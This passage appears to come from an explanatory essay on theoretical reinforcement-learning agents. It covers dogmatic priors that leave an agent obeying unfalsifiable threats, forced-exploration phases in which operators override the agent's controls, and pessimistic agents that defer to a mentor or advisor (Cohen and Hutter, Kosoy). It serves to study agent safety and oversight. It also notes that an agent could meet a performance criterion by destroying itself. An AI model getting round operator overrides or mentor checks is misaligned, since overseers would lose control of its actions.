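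An overly generous prior can mislead the optimist instead. If a third prior gave 99% of its weight to "d yields reward 1 forever", the agent would follow d. But a false promise is easier to expose than a false threat, because an agent that acts on a promise tests it. Here, the first reward below 1 would refute the promise. A promise of much later rewards takes longer to refute, but discounting also makes it less attractive.

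For the version with several priors, Sunehag and Hutter prove convergence under two assumptions. Every prior must give each history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability, and at least one prior must be optimistic about the true environment. For finite classes of deterministic hypotheses, they also prove an upper bound on the number of errors. This bound is proportional to the number of environments or, if the environments are combinations of simpler laws, to the number of laws. For example, if each of 20 features follows one of two laws, the 40 laws combine into about a million environments, and a bound proportional to 40 is far more useful than one proportional to a million.

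These results measure how well the agent acts given what has already happened, so an agent that is already ruined isn't counted as still making errors. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could meet this standard by destroying itself. They therefore suggest an agent that first pessimistically rules out every action that leads to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest.

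What the agent does in the running example depends on what counts as a disaster. If only a payoff of 0 counts, the agent rules out b, c and d because of A and follows a, as the maximin agent does. If a payoff of 0.2 also counts, the agent also rules out a and has no actions left. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge the same problem in the heaven-and-hell pair, where the agent would have to reconsider both actions it had ruled out.

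### Forcing the agent to learn before it acts

One participant in the 2015 discussion proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which the operators would override the agent's controls and make it produce various outputs until it had unlearned the threat. The participant thought that all universal priors should lead to the same result if the phase was long enough, though a ridiculous prior would take a ridiculously long time.

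As shown earlier, one forced step along d frees a Bayesian agent from $T$ if $H$ is true. But if $T$ is true, the same step dooms the agent, so the operators need an independent reason to think the threat is false.

Another participant asked how anyone would know that the agent had explored enough. The agent's prior might give a large weight to an environment just like ours except that blowing up the sun would make many good things happen. No training phase could safely test that hypothesis, and the agent might act on it later.

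Training can also fail to test a threat because the threat starts too late. Suppose a delayed version of the dogmatic hypothesis $\nu$ copies $\xi$ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from $\pi$ only after that. If the operators train the agent for a million steps, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything it sees. A prior that favoured the delayed version by 99 to 1 would still favour it by the same ratio when training ended. A longer training phase would expose this version, but not one whose punishments start after the longer phase ends.

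The critic then argued that the learning phase was unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent would already explore as much as it should, and inadequate with a bad one. Forced exploration would help only with an intermediate kind of prior that reliably became good after a known amount of training, and the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior.

The proponent replied that a formula for the right prior wouldn't be enough, because a real agent can't immediately calculate everything the formula implies. The agent would start with a distorted version of the prior and would still need a protected period in which to learn. This is a reasonable argument for supervising a new agent, but it doesn't answer the objection about threats that training can't test.

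In a related exchange, one person suggested a minimum rate of exploration that would suit any prior. Another objected that no single rate could be right. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, which depends on the prior. The first person accepted that choosing a rate and choosing a prior were equivalent in theory, but thought a good rate might be easier to find.

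### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

If exploring is dangerous, the agent can leave it to someone who already knows the dangers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is normally very cautious but can ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action for it.

At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses by their current weights and adds them to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a fixed level $\beta$. It then applies maximin to the hypotheses in that set. An infra-Bayesian agent also combines weights with worst cases, but this agent uses the weights only to choose which hypotheses to consider.

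Without a mentor, such an agent can follow any of the three threats in the running example. The table uses the first prior, in which A, B and C have weights 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40.

| Level of pessimism, $\beta$ | Hypotheses kept | Agent follows | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | C | c | 1 |
| From 0.40 to just below 0.75 | B and C | b | 0.4 |
| 0.75 or above | A, B and C | a | 0.2 |

The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one hypothesis about the world and one about how the mentor behaves, each according to its current weight. It then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0. This second rule handles the hypothesis "you are doomed whatever you do", which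 leaves a pure maximin agent with no basis for choosing.

A mentor who knows that a threat is false can free the agent from it. Suppose $T$ and $H$ have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent keeps both, and it is sure that the mentor would follow d. The agent's worst-case value is 0.5, from following b. It draws $H$ a quarter of the time, and then the mentor's value is 0.9, which is higher by 0.4. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, it is below 0.4 with a 20% chance, so the agent asks the mentor on 5% of its steps. If $H$ is true, the mentor's first action refutes $T$.

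With a dogmatic prior that gives $H$ only 1% of the weight, the agent asks the mentor for help about once every 500 steps. The prior only delays the correction. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. But if the mentor also believes in the threat and always follows b, the agent may never learn that d is better.

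### How doom hypotheses make the agent cautious

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem relies on the agent having doom hypotheses. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

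Leike and Hutter used a fixed ratio like this to show that obedience never refutes the dogmatic threat. Here the same fact keeps the agent safe. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the hypotheses the agent keeps, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses another action or, if every action has a worst case of 0, asks the mentor. It doesn't have to know which events are harmful, or even be able to recognise a catastrophe.

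The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. (Cohen and Hutter write this weight as a product of two factors.) The formula shows how much pessimism the guarantee requires. If $\mu_E$ has a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, a guarantee of 99% needs a $\beta$ within about one hundred-millionth of 1.

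Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If $\mu$ then has weight ½ and $\mu_E$ is 1,024 times less probable, a $\beta$ within about five millionths of 1 would be enough.

The theorem applies to unprecedented events in general, including beneficial ones. The agent avoids causing them because it can't rule out that they lead to ruin. Cohen and Hutter sum up the result as "pessimists respect precedent". The agent can still do better than its mentor in familiar ways. In one of their examples, "heads" gives a reward of 1, "tails" gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

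All these results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum. The safety theorem also requires the class of hypotheses to contain $\mu_E$, so recognising $E$ can't take more computing time or memory than the class allows. The performance results hold only in the long run and don't limit how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. The agent can't be run in practice unless its class of hypotheses is very simple.

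Cohen and colleagues describe a related agent, Mentee, that asks its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. Otherwise it maximises expected reward like an ordinary Bayesian. If its horizon is bounded, it also eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. It doesn't assume the worst, so the theorem about unprecedented events doesn't apply to it.

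### Learning from what an advisor avoids

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a stronger performance result for a much smaller class of problems. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. At any step, it can delegate its action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls "$\epsilon$-sane". It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has a probability greater than $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. It can otherwise choose badly. On slot machines without traps, an advisor that chooses at random is $\epsilon$-sane if $\epsilon$ is small enough, and the agent still learns which machine is best.

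Each hypothesis describes both the world and how a sane advisor would behave in it. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling. But before it takes an action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If not, it delegates to the advisor.

In the running example, the agent would delegate its first action, because each of the three threats forbids the actions that the others require. A sane advisor takes the first action of sequence a only if A is true. If it does, the agent can discard B and C and follow a for a payoff of 1. The agent avoids the worst-case regret of 24/47 that it would face alone, as long as a few states are enough to describe the sequences.

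The advisor's behaviour can also be evidence about a threat that nobody tests. Suppose $T$ and $H$ start with equal weights and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If $H$ is true, the advisor has more than a 10% chance of following d each time the agent delegates, so the agent learns that the threat is false after fewer than ten delegations on average. If $T$ is true, the advisor always follows b. After 50 delegations without any d, the weight of $H$ is at most about 0.5%, so the agent is confident that the threat is real without ever having defied it. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't learn this way, because it treats the world and the mentor's policy as independent, so the mentor's choices don't directly affect its beliefs about the world.

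Kosoy proves that, for a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the agent's regret is at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Where the theorem applies, making the agent's horizon a hundred times as long (for example, by raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999) cuts the bound on regret to about a third and roughly triples the number of delegations.

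The constant grows with the number of hypotheses, and doubling that number nearly triples the bound. The designer also has to set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. AIXI's infinite class of environments is far outside the theorem's scope. Even in the cases the theorem covers, the agent depends on an advisor who never acts on a false promise or defies a true threat, so someone must already know, at least in practice, which actions lead to ruin.
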